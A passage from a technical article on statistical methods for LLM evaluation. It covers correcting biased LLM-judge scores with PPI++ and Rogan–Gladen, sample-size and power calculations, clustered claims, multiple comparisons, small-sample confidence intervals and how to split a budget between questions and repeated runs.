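| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.6 points | ±10.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.6 points | ±5.4 points |

PPI++ is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction because it uses the share of good answers in the labeled sample, while Rogan–Gladen uses the sample only to estimate the judge's error rates.

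*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that PPI stays valid even if the judge is poor, because the judge's scores never count as the truth. However, PPI++ is guaranteed to be at least as precise as human labels alone only when the sample is large. With few labels, the weight given to the judge's scores is a rough estimate, so Arawjo pulls it toward a more stable value. This slightly reduces statistical power when the judge is very good.

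### Comparisons and graded scores

To compare two systems on the same questions, the evaluator applies the formula to the difference between their scores:

Corrected gap = human gap on the labeled questions + weight × (judge gap on all questions − judge gap on the labeled questions)

Suppose people score B one point higher than A on the labeled questions, while the judge's scores favor B by seven points on those questions and by six points on all questions. With a weight of 1, the corrected gap is 0.01 + (0.06 − 0.07) = 0. The judge's scores overstated B's lead by six points on the labeled questions, so the formula subtracts six points from B's lead on all questions.

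People have to label both systems' answers to each sampled question, because the correction starts from the difference between the two human scores. The correlation that matters is between that difference and the difference between the judge's two scores. A judge may correlate well with people on single scores because it recognizes that some questions produce worse answers from every system, yet be unable to tell which of two systems did better.

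The correction can also reveal a real gain that the judge missed. In Arawjo's synthetic example, the new feedback was shorter but better by about 1.5 points, and the judge did not detect the improvement. With human labels on 15 of the 60 practice sessions, the corrected gain was 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). The correction did not require knowing that the judge preferred long answers, but its result depended on the sample, and it changed the verdict in about 63% of repeated draws.

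PPI needs no change for scores with more than two values. The formula can use TREC's support weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 directly, as well as ratings from 1 to 5. The human and judge scales don't have to match, because the formula's own weight converts one into the other. Arawjo extends the method to nine standard significance tests, including paired tests and tests based on ranks. In simulations with no true difference, the tests' false-positive rates stayed close to the intended 5%.

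The corrected tests also removed the false finding about student essays, in which a panel of judges had scored essays on four topics differently even though they were equally good. With 30 labeled essays per topic, the overall difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected analysis produced a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as an analysis of the human labels alone.

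The Rogan–Gladen correction is harder to extend to more than two grades. It needs two error rates for two grades, six for three grades, and 30 for six grades. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that favored the middle of a six-grade scale, much as GPT-4o favored "partial support" at TREC. The judge gave the grade "weak accept" to 312 of 1,000 items when the correct number was 250. A correction based on 200 labels reduced this to 265 on average, but the corrected count varied about five times as much between repetitions as the uncorrected one.

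### Reusing one system's labels for another

Labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to every later system. Suppose the developer labels only answers from system A and uses A's error rates to correct B's score:

System B: (0.815 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.65 = 0.79

B now appears nine points better than A, although the two are equally good and the raw scores differed by six points. When two systems share a calibration, the specificity cancels and the correction becomes:

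Corrected gap = measured gap ÷ J

The correction is right if the judge errs equally often on both systems. If part of the gap between their scores is false, the correction enlarges that part too.

Lee and colleagues defend reusing error rates by assuming that the rates stay the same. Fiedler tested what happens when they change, first in simulations where the true gap between the two systems was five points. In one series, J was only 0.30 on the first system and rose from 0.30 to 0.60 on the second. When it reached 0.60, the shared Rogan–Gladen correction was further from the true gap than the raw scores were, and its intervals contained that gap less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each system was much more stable.

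The same failure occurs in real data, on the exam questions where two judges had ranked Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 in the wrong order. Fiedler treated Qwen as the established system, estimated the judges' error rates on its answers, and applied those rates to Gemma as well. The table gives Gemma's score minus Qwen's in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw scores | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
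|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

In biology, Gemma was better by 4.8 points, but the shared calibration put Qwen ahead by 22 or 33 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The raw scores already put Qwen ahead, and the correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections gave biology intervals that included zero but were very wide, running from −64 points to +35 or +53, even though they used twice as many labels as either the shared calibration or PPI++.

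PPI++ was nearly right in mathematics. In biology it found the correct winner but overstated Gemma's lead by about ten points. The overstatement was almost the same with both judges, so the labeled questions may have happened to favor Gemma. When J is close to zero, PPI++ relies mostly on the labeled answers, so more judge scores can't make up for an unlucky sample of labeled questions.

These were short answers to multiple-choice questions, and the judge read a model's reasoning with the final choice removed. Nobody has published the same comparison for long answers with citations. The same arithmetic would apply, but the errors could be much larger or smaller.

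Using PPI with another system's labels has the same problem. Fiedler shows that the weight would have to be 1 ÷ J to give the right answer, which turns the formula into the Rogan–Gladen correction. Checking whether J is similar for both systems may not catch the problem. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still produced a false gap. The check also requires labels from both systems, and a developer who has those can correct each system separately.

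### How many human labels can a judge replace?

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and judge scores. Arawjo uses this formula for the number of human labels that would be as informative as the labels and judge scores together:

Effective labels = labels ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels ÷ judged answers))

With 30 labels among 300 judged answers, the results are:

| Squared correlation (ρ²) | Effective labels |
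|---|---|
| 0.2 | 37 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.6 | 65 |
| 0.8 | 107 |

Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. In simulations with 1,000 judged items, the average gain at 0.4 was equivalent to 57% more human labels, while at 0.2 the gain could be as small as 6%. Arawjo's software does not correct scores with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 per system. These thresholds and minimums are rules of thumb. With 30 labels, a 57% gain is equivalent to about 17 more, and whether that justifies building and checking a judge depends on what a label costs.

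The published TREC 2024 counts give a rough estimate of the gain for long answers with citations. For GPT-4o's support grades, ρ² is about 0.29, so adding the judge's scores would make each human label worth at most 1.4 labels used alone. For its nugget verdicts, with only full matches counted as a pass, ρ² is about 0.44, and each label would be worth at most 1.8. Both values are for single verdicts. The correlation may be higher or lower for averages over whole answers, and newer judges may do better.

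Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that there is no cleverer correction waiting to be found. For pass-or-fail verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the labels by more than:

Largest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated system's true score. In that case, a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it scores.

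The condition means that the theorem covers any judge that agrees with people no more often than one that passes every answer without reading it. A given judge saves less labeling work as systems improve. The judge from the example, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, agrees with people on 87.5% of answers from a system with a true rate of 0.70. Each label is then worth up to 1.9 labels used without the judge. On a system with a true rate of 0.95, the judge's agreement rises to 94%, but each label is worth only about 1.4.

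The gains on real data were also modest. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on the exam benchmark MMLU and had GPT-4 judge chatbot answers from MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the largest possible gain stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a verdict helped somewhat, but the gain was still below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

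The limit is higher when judging is easier than the task itself. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four. Checking one citation against one passage is probably easier than writing a report, so a judge might save more human labels there, although GPT-4o's results at TREC suggest that this isn't guaranteed.

### When the labeled answers differ from the rest

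PPI assumes that the labeled answers are a random sample of all the answers. Suppose an evaluator of system A wants a better estimate of specificity and keeps labeling until there are 100 good and 100 bad answers, discarding any extra good ones. People pass 50% of the retained answers, and the judge passes 62.5% of them, compared with 75.5% of all answers. With a weight of 1, PPI gives 0.50 + (0.755 − 0.625) = 0.63, seven percentage points below the true rate of 0.70. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 0.70, because balancing the labels changed the share of good answers but not the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations.

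That protection disappears if the evaluator chooses answers by the judge's verdict, which is tempting because the failures are interesting to read. Suppose half of the labeled answers come from the judge's passes and half from its fails. The apparent sensitivity falls to 0.86 and the apparent specificity rises to 0.88, so the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 0.86. PPI with a weight of 1 gives 0.77. The evaluator can still recover the true rate by treating the two groups separately. People pass 88% of the answers that the judge passed and 14% of those it failed, so:

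0.755 × 0.88 + 0.245 × 0.14 = 0.70

The judge's error rates can also change when a newer system makes subtler mistakes, and neither method will detect this from old labels. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the corrected results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lets the error rates vary between groups of answers. Each group then needs enough labels, which is difficult with a small set.

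Even with a random sample, the correction will be too small if developers read the judge's mistakes on the labeled answers and adjust its prompt, because the judge will then fit those answers better than the others. Arawjo recommends tuning the judge on separate data. A similar problem arises if the judge happens to match every label in a set of 30, because PPI then treats it as perfect. To guard against this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per system, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails.

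### Errors in the human labels

Both corrections move the judge's average toward the human average, whether or not the human labels are right. At TREC 2024, PPI would have lowered GPT-4o's mean support score from 0.64 to about 0.53, the assessors' mean. But the person who reviewed disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors sided with GPT-4o more often, so the correction might have made the estimate worse.

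Human raters also make errors, so the formula for the judged rate applies to them too. If raters wrongly fail 10% of good answers and wrongly pass 10% of bad ones, a true pass rate of 0.70 is measured as 0.66, and a true gap of ten points between two systems is measured as eight. A majority vote of three raters with independent errors would cut each error rate to 2.8% and give a measured gap of about 9.4 points. But if the raters prefer one system's style, their labels have the same kind of differential error as a biased judge's scores, and a majority vote won't remove it.

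Raters should label without seeing the judge's verdict, because seeing it first will probably make the judge's measured error too small. Where possible, they also shouldn't know which system wrote the answer. Arawjo notes that PPI can work with raters who disagree, but it can't create a shared standard for them. Experts often disagree about which of two reports is better overall. For that preference, the corrected score estimates how often this group of raters would prefer each system, and another group might give a different answer.

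Some methods need no human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates error rates from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect measurements, such as different judges. The method assumes that their errors are independent given the correct answer and observed features, such as an item's difficulty. LLM judges probably often violate this assumption, since the nine models in Kohli's panel shared many of their errors. The paper recommends human labels when independence is doubtful and collecting them is feasible.

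## How many test questions are needed to detect a real gain?

Even perfectly correcting the judge's scores does not remove the random error that comes from the choice of test questions. The spread of scores within the test set shows how large this error is likely to be.

Few researchers calculate in advance how many test questions they need. *NLPStatTest* (2020), which presents a toolkit for comparing language systems, describes such power analysis as rare in natural language processing but standard in psychology and clinical trials. A review that Arawjo cites found that only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks reported any statistics.

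### Standard error, significance and power

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 50 questions, a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, and B's average is 0.05 higher. On single questions, the difference varies widely. B may be 0.40 ahead on one and 0.20 behind on another. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, then:

Standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of questions) = 0.25 ÷ √50 = 0.035

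The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the true gap. For about 95% of question samples, the true gap lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured average. This range is the 95% confidence interval, which here is 0.05 ± 0.07, or −0.02 to 0.12.

A gap is significant at the 5% level if this interval excludes zero. B's lead isn't significant, because two equally good systems would differ by at least 0.05 in about 16% of such tests (a p-value of 0.16). But the result doesn't show that the systems are equal, since the interval also includes a gain of 0.10.

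Power is the probability of a significant result when the gain is real. With 50 questions, the measured gap must reach 1.96 × 0.035 = 0.069 to be significant. If B's true gain is 0.05, a test of this size will detect it only 29% of the time.

For 80% power, the true gain has to exceed the significance threshold by 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of measured gaps are higher than the true gap minus that amount. This gives:

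True gain = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard deviation ÷ √n

Solving for the number of questions, n:

n = 7.85 × variance ÷ gain²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding.

| True gain | Questions, SD 0.15 | Questions, SD 0.25 | Questions, SD 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 | 49 | 96 |
| 0.05 | 71 | 196 | 385 |
| 0.03 | 196 | 545 | 1,070 |
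| 0.02 | 440 | 1,230 | 2,400 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. For small tests, the formula gives slightly too few questions because it assumes the standard deviation is known. A t-test estimates the standard deviation from the data and needs about two more questions.

The developer has to estimate the standard deviation before the test, from earlier results on the same benchmark or from a pilot. A pilot of 30 questions gives only a rough estimate. The true standard deviation could plausibly be 20% lower or 34% higher, so if the calculation gives 196 questions, the number actually needed could be anywhere from 124 to 355. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends calculating power for a range of plausible values. It also advises against calculating power after the test from the measured gain,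 because this only restates the p-value.

### What pairing saves

The calculation above is paired, because it uses the difference between the two systems on each question. Some questions are hard for every system, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the differences:

Variance of the differences = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × correlation × SD of A × SD of B

If each system's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the differences is 0.0625 + 0.0625 − 0.0625 = 0.0625. The differences therefore have a standard deviation of 0.25, as in the example. If A and B had answered different questions, their scores would be uncorrelated and the variance would be twice as large. Detecting a five-point gain would then take about 392 questions for each system, instead of 196 questions answered by both. With a correlation of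 0.8, a paired test would need only about 78 questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the reduction in variance from paired comparisons "free" and recommends them wherever possible. In a worked example that assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, Miller calculates that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but the paper's formula gives half. The estimate of 969 questions to detect a three-point gain should therefore be about 727.

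Pairing requires both systems' scores on every question. A developer who has only a competitor's published average must use the unpaired calculation, even if both systems answered the same questions.

When each answer simply passes or fails, only the questions on which one system passes and the other fails affect the comparison:

Variance of the differences = share of questions with different verdicts − gain²

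In an example from Card and colleagues, a new system has a true gain of two points over an old one, and the test has 500 items. The two systems have the same result on 90% of the items, the new one alone is right on 6%, and the old one alone is right on 4%. In simulations, power was only about 25%. The formula gives about 1,950 items for 80% power, which fits their finding that 2,000 items give nearly 80%. If the systems had the same result on 97.5% of items, 500 would be enough, because there would be much less noise around the same two-point gain.

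### What real test sets can detect

When the number of questions is fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gain that the test detects with 80% power. The table shows this effect, in points out of 100, for the sizes of test sets used for long answers.

| Questions | Where this size occurs | SD 0.15 | SD 0.25 | SD 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | *Insider Knowledge*, first experiment | 9.6 | 16.1 | 22.5 |
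| 36 | Support and nugget studies at TREC 2024 | 7.0 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| 50 | *DEER* | 5.9 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| 100 | Each of two question sets in the ScholarQA-CS2 study | 4.2 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| 144 | *DRBench Pro* | 3.5 | 5.8 | 8.2 |

The standard deviations are assumptions, since the right value depends on the systems and the score. Even with the smallest standard deviation, none of these test sets could reliably detect a two-point gain. With 100 questions and a standard deviation of 0.15, the power to detect a gain of that size is about 27%.

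Small test sets can be enough to detect large effects. The 19 requests in *Insider Knowledge* were probably enough to show that access to the assessors' nuggets raised nugget recall, but they would be far too few to choose between two prompts whose scores differ by three points.

Human evaluations are also usually small. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons in papers from a 2019 conference on language processing and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer. People also use rating scales differently, which adds another source of variation. In simulations based on several large sets of ratings, the most common design, with 100 items and three raters per item, was underpowered for differences smaller than about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when ratings varied less, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required at least ten raters per item.

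### A thousand claims are not a thousand questions

A benchmark with 50 long answers may contain 1,000 claims, but its effective sample size is usually smaller than 1,000 because claims in the same answer tend to succeed or fail together. If the system's search returned a poor source, several claims may rely on it, and an obscure topic makes the whole answer harder to support.

Survey researchers measure the loss with the design effect. If each answer has m claims, and the correlation between the verdicts on two claims from the same answer is r, then:

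Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Effective number of claims = total claims ÷ design effect

With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same answer, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so 1,000 claims are as informative as about 208 independent ones. If 80% of the claims are supported, treating them as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 2.5 points, but the correct margin is 5.4 points.

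Longer answers hardly help. Doubling the claims in each of the 50 answers from 20 to 40 raises the effective number of claims only from 208 to 227, and with 50 answers it can never exceed 250. Testing 100 answers of 20 claims each would raise it to 417.

The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and actual values vary greatly between kinds of data. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect for groups of related test problems. In a set of school mathematics problems where each template produces many variants with different names and numbers, the correlation between variants was 0.74 for the small model that Qiu tested. The standard error was 2.7 points for a test with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval, which ignores the grouping, contained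 the true score only 51% of the time.

Programming tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04, but drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random still raised the standard error by about a quarter. The correlation between claims in a long answer could lie anywhere between these cases, so a developer has to measure it.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to calculate one score per answer, then the difference between the two systems on each question. The paired formula then needs no adjustment for correlated claims, because their correlation already affects the spread of the differences. Questions can also be related, such as when several ask about the same lawsuit. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which include the correlations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, clustered standard errors were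 three times as large as ordinary standard errors.

Clustered standard errors work poorly when there are few groups, because ten templates give little information about how much templates differ. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from other problems and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With one attempt per problem, the resulting intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated test sets. Intervals made by resampling whole templates from the ten-template set contained it only 85% of the time. Qiu recommends using at least 15 groups to estimate the correlation. Earlier results on the same benchmark can also be used for the estimate. On the programming tasks, results from three other systems were nearly as useful as results from ten.

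### How judge errors raise the number of questions

If a judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems, it shrinks the measured gap to Youden's J times the true gain. With the same spread of scores, the formula becomes:

n = 7.85 × variance ÷ (J × gain)²

The number of questions needed therefore rises by a factor of 1/J². With a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting a true gain of five points takes 196 questions if the judge's verdicts are all correct, and about 400 if J is 0.70. GPT-4o's J for full citation support at TREC 2024 was 0.48, which would require about 850 questions.

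The spread won't stay exactly the same, though. When the score is an average over many claims, an imperfect judge also shrinks the real differences between questions, and many of its random errors average out, so the increase can be smaller than 1/J². When each answer gets a single pass or fail, the judge's random errors add to the spread and the increase is larger.

Suppose system A passes 70% of questions by human labels and system B passes 75%, with different verdicts on 20% of questions. Detecting the gain would take about 620 questions with human labels. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.80 and independent errors on the two answers would give different verdicts on 32% of questions and show a gap of only 3.5 points. Detecting the gain with this judge would take about 2,020 questions, more than three times as many. The smaller gap alone would multiply the number by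 1/J², or about two, and the additional differing verdicts account for the rest of the increase.

This calculation covers only errors that affect both systems equally, since more questions do not remove differential error.

### Why small tests exaggerate the gains they find

Low power causes missed gains and also makes significant results less reliable. Suppose the true gain is 0.03, the standard deviation is 0.25 and the test has 50 questions. Power is then about 14%. Since the measured gap has to reach 0.069 to be significant, any significant result in B's favor is at least 2.3 times the true gain. On average, significant results overstate the gain by a factor of 2.9, and about 2% of them favor the worse system.

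The measured gap is correct on average across all tests, but it is exaggerated when developers keep or publish only the significant results. Card and colleagues call this exaggeration Type-M error, for magnitude, and call a significant result in the wrong direction a Type-S error, for sign. In their example with a true gain of two points, a typical significant result on 500 items would show a gain of nearly four points, an exaggeration by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, the factor would fall to 1.1.

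"With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" also reports that typical improvements on some benchmarks were too small to detect. On MRPC, a set of 1,725 sentence pairs, the estimated minimum detectable effect was 1.62 points, but papers that claimed a new best result reported an average improvement of 0.63 points. A small test is more likely to detect a gain when chance has inflated it, so a developer who reads about a surprisingly large gain on a small test should expect a smaller one on new questions, even if the original researchers made no mistakes.

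### Choosing the best of many variants

Developers usually test more than one change. Suppose they try 20 variants of a prompt on the same 50 questions, and all of them are exactly as good as the current version. If the per-question score differences between any two versions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the highest-scoring variant will beat the current version by 4.7 points on average, even though its expected advantage on new questions is zero.

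Arawjo measured how often a small test set leads a developer to choose the wrong prompt. A small model sorted 120 customer-support tickets into categories using each of eight prompts, which showed which prompt was best on the full set. Arawjo then drew 5,000 random samples of 20 tickets. A developer who chose the highest-scoring prompt in the sample would have picked a worse one 43% of the time.

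Significance tests need an adjustment too. With 20 independent comparisons between equally good systems, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

This figure is lower when the comparisons share questions and a current version, because their results are then correlated, but it remains far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 must be significant at the 0.25% level. This raises the 7.85 in the sample-size formula to 14.9. Detecting a five-point gain then requires about 373 questions instead of 196, so testing 20 variants takes less than twice as many questions as testing one.

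Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when comparisons are correlated. With at least 30 test items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which uses the correlations in the data. But no correction makes up for having too few questions. For the 28 possible comparisons among the eight prompts, Arawjo's corrected intervals almost always contained the true difference, but they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80 tickets.

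Developers can also choose the best variant on one set of questions and test only that variant on another. This single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and the second set gives an unbiased estimate of the gain. The chosen variant's score on the first set is usually too high, especially if developers used the same questions to improve the system.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) measured how much language models improve the harnesses they write, which are programs that organize calls to a model. In each of 27 runs, a model wrote a harness for playing puzzle games and revised it twice after seeing results from five games. Scores rose by 8.42 points on those five games but by only 2.80 on 20 games not used for revision (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35). The interval implies a standard error of about 2.2 across runs. Multiplying this by 2.80, the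 standard factor for 80% power at the 5% significance level, gives a minimum detectable effect of 6.3 points, close to the 6.5 the paper reports. The study was therefore too small to show whether the revisions had a modest real benefit.

Choosing a version by its development score can still help. When the researchers took each run's best-scoring version on the five games, the gain on the other 20 games rose to 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68). They devised this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

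Adding questions until a result becomes significant is another form of selection. A developer who tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant gap will get a false positive about 14% of the time. Developers can avoid this by fixing the number of questions in advance or using a stricter threshold for each test.

### Intervals and tests for small samples

The 1.96 in the confidence interval comes from the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve. With few questions, this approximation can be very inaccurate for pass rates. If all 20 answers pass, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%. If 18 of 20 pass, it runs from 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval, which uses the standard error implied by each possible true rate, gives 84% to 100% for 20 passes and 70% to 97% for 18.

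In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 test sets with 3 to 100 pass-or-fail questions. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval for a single system contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often on smaller sets. The usual intervals were also too narrow for paired comparisons and for grouped questions, even with clustered standard errors.

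Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead. It draws thousands of samples from the test results, with repeats allowed, and uses the spread of their averages to estimate the uncertainty. These samples contain only the original results, so they tend to understate the uncertainty. With 19 questions and bell-shaped differences, a bootstrap interval is about 9% narrower than one from a t-test and contains the true gap about 93% of the time.

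Arawjo compared methods on simulated and real results with fewer than 100 items and advises against the bootstrap at that size. On paired pass-or-fail data, no version of the bootstrap reached the intended 95% coverage, even with 100 items. The smooth bootstrap did on graded scores, but its intervals became too wide. In the comparison of eight prompts, bootstrap intervals corrected for 28 comparisons missed at least one true difference in about 90% of samples.

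| Task | Miller | Bowyer and colleagues | Arawjo (15 to 100 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of one system | Average ± 1.96 standard errors | Wilson or Bayesian interval | Wilson interval |
| Two systems, pass or fail, same questions | Paired difference ± 1.96 standard errors | Paired Bayesian interval | Bonett–Price interval |
| Two systems, continuous scores, same questions | Paired difference ± 1.96 standard errors | – | t-interval on a transformed scale |
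| Bootstrap | Usually unnecessary | Too narrow | Avoid |

A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which true rates are plausible and updates it with the results. Here, the assumption is that all rates are equally likely. The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary question that only A passes and one that only B passes, so its width cannot shrink to zero when the systems have identical results. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval was more reliable than the Bayesian one in the worst cases and faster to compute.

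The three sources disagree less than they appear to in this table. Miller writes about large benchmarks and suggests that new ones contain at least 1,000 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions. For small sets, Arawjo's choices seem the safest because they come from the widest range of simulations and include graded scores. Arawjo also found that standard significance tests remained reliable with few items, though somewhat conservative. The recommended tests are the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for graded scores and a version of McNemar's test for pass-or-fail scores. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

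For long answers with fractional scores, the number of questions usually matters more than the choice of interval. With 19 questions and a standard deviation of 0.25, using a t-test instead of the normal approximation raises the minimum detectable effect from 16 points to 17. Using 100 questions lowers it to 7 points.

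## How many repeated runs are needed, and how should a budget be divided?

If a developer repeats a test on the same questions, both systems write new answers, the judge gives new verdicts, and the gap between the systems changes. The differences on single questions therefore vary for two reasons. The question variance measures how much the true gap differs from one question to the next, where the true gap on a question is the average over endless repetitions. The run variance measures how much the gap on one question changes when both systems answer again and the judge grades again. With n questions and K runs of each system on each question:

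Variance of the average gap = question variance ÷ n + run variance ÷ (n × K)

Suppose the question part has a standard deviation of 0.15 and the run part 0.20. With one run, the total variance per question is 0.0225 + 0.04 = 0.0625, so the standard deviation is 0.25, as in many of the earlier examples. The smallest gain a test can detect with 80% power is again 2.80 standard errors.

| Design | Answers per system | Smallest detectable gain |
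|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, one run | 50 | 0.099 |
| 50 questions, five runs | 250 | 0.069 |
| 50 questions, unlimited runs | – | 0.059 |
| 100 questions, one run | 100 | 0.070 |

Running 100 questions once is almost as effective as running 50 questions five times, and it requires 100 answers per system instead of 250. More runs do not reduce the first term of the formula, so even with unlimited runs, 50 questions would only detect the same gain as about 139 questions run once.

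The run variance itself has two parts. If the judge grades each answer M times and the evaluator averages the grades, then:

Run variance = generation variance + judging variance ÷ M

Suppose generation accounts for 0.03 of the 0.04 run-to-run variance and judging for 0.01. Grading each of the 50 answers five times lowers the smallest detectable gain only from 0.099 to 0.092. Generating five answers per question and grading each once lowers it to 0.069, because averaging over new answers, each with its own verdict, reduces both sources of variance.

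For systems that search the live web, generation variance includes changes in the search results. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 140 research tasks with images, notes that new reports also depend on providers' changes to their models. If a developer runs system A one week and system B the next, such a change affects all of B's answers, so adding more questions won't average it out. Running both systems on each question at about the same time avoids most of this problem. Saving the reports and the pages they cite allows another judge to grade the same material later.

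### A fixed test set or questions of this kind

The formula so far treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced a guide to evaluation statistics in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The average score can be the same for both, but the uncertainty is different.

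A claim about only the fixed test set doesn't need to account for question variance, because it doesn't generalize to other questions. In the worked example, running 50 questions once would make a gain of 0.079 on those questions detectable, and running them five times would lower that to 0.035. With unlimited runs, even a tiny gain would be detectable. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

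A company that produces the same 50 market reports every month may only want to know which system writes those 50 better, in which case a claim about that fixed set is the right one. But most developers want to know how a system will do on questions users haven't asked yet. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the difference with a true-or-false test of 100 questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if each model gives the same answers every time the test is repeated, the second model isn't reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

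The standard deviation between complete runs of a benchmark therefore measures only the variation that comes from rerunning it. An error bar based on it supports a claim about that fixed set of questions but is too narrow for a claim about new ones.

### Two studies of repeated runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models with two agent programs on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. They repeated each of 12 configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts. Automated tests checked the results, so the variation did not come from a language model's verdicts. The share of tasks solved had a standard deviation between runs of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

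For two systems with the same standard deviation, the number of runs needed for 80% power is:

Runs per system = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation of one run's score ÷ gain)²

If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain with 80% power takes about 9 runs per system, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. These counts apply only to claims about the same 500 tasks. A claim about programming tasks of this kind in general must also allow for the choice of tasks. If the true gap between systems has a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, the standard error is 0.71 points from the nine runs and 0.67 points from the choice of tasks, or 0.97 points combined. Power to detect a two-point gain then falls from 80% to about 54%. For a one-point gain, power would be only about 26% with 36 runs and about 32% with unlimited runs.

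Setting the temperature to zero, which tells a model to choose the most probable next token each time, did not make the results repeatable. One configuration still solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of tasks, depending on the run. A temperature of zero can also change what the test measures, since another model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Small differences grow over a long task. In one case, two attempts began with the same 93 tokens, but then one searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Research systems also choose each search based on earlier results, so their reports probably vary in a similar way.

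Repetition was less useful in a study of simpler tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models solve 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. They calculated the largest factor by which repetition could reduce the variance of a model's score:

Ceiling = 1 + run variance ÷ question variance

The median was 1.34 and the highest value 1.71. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. The gain is small because models got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems, which left little random variation to average out.

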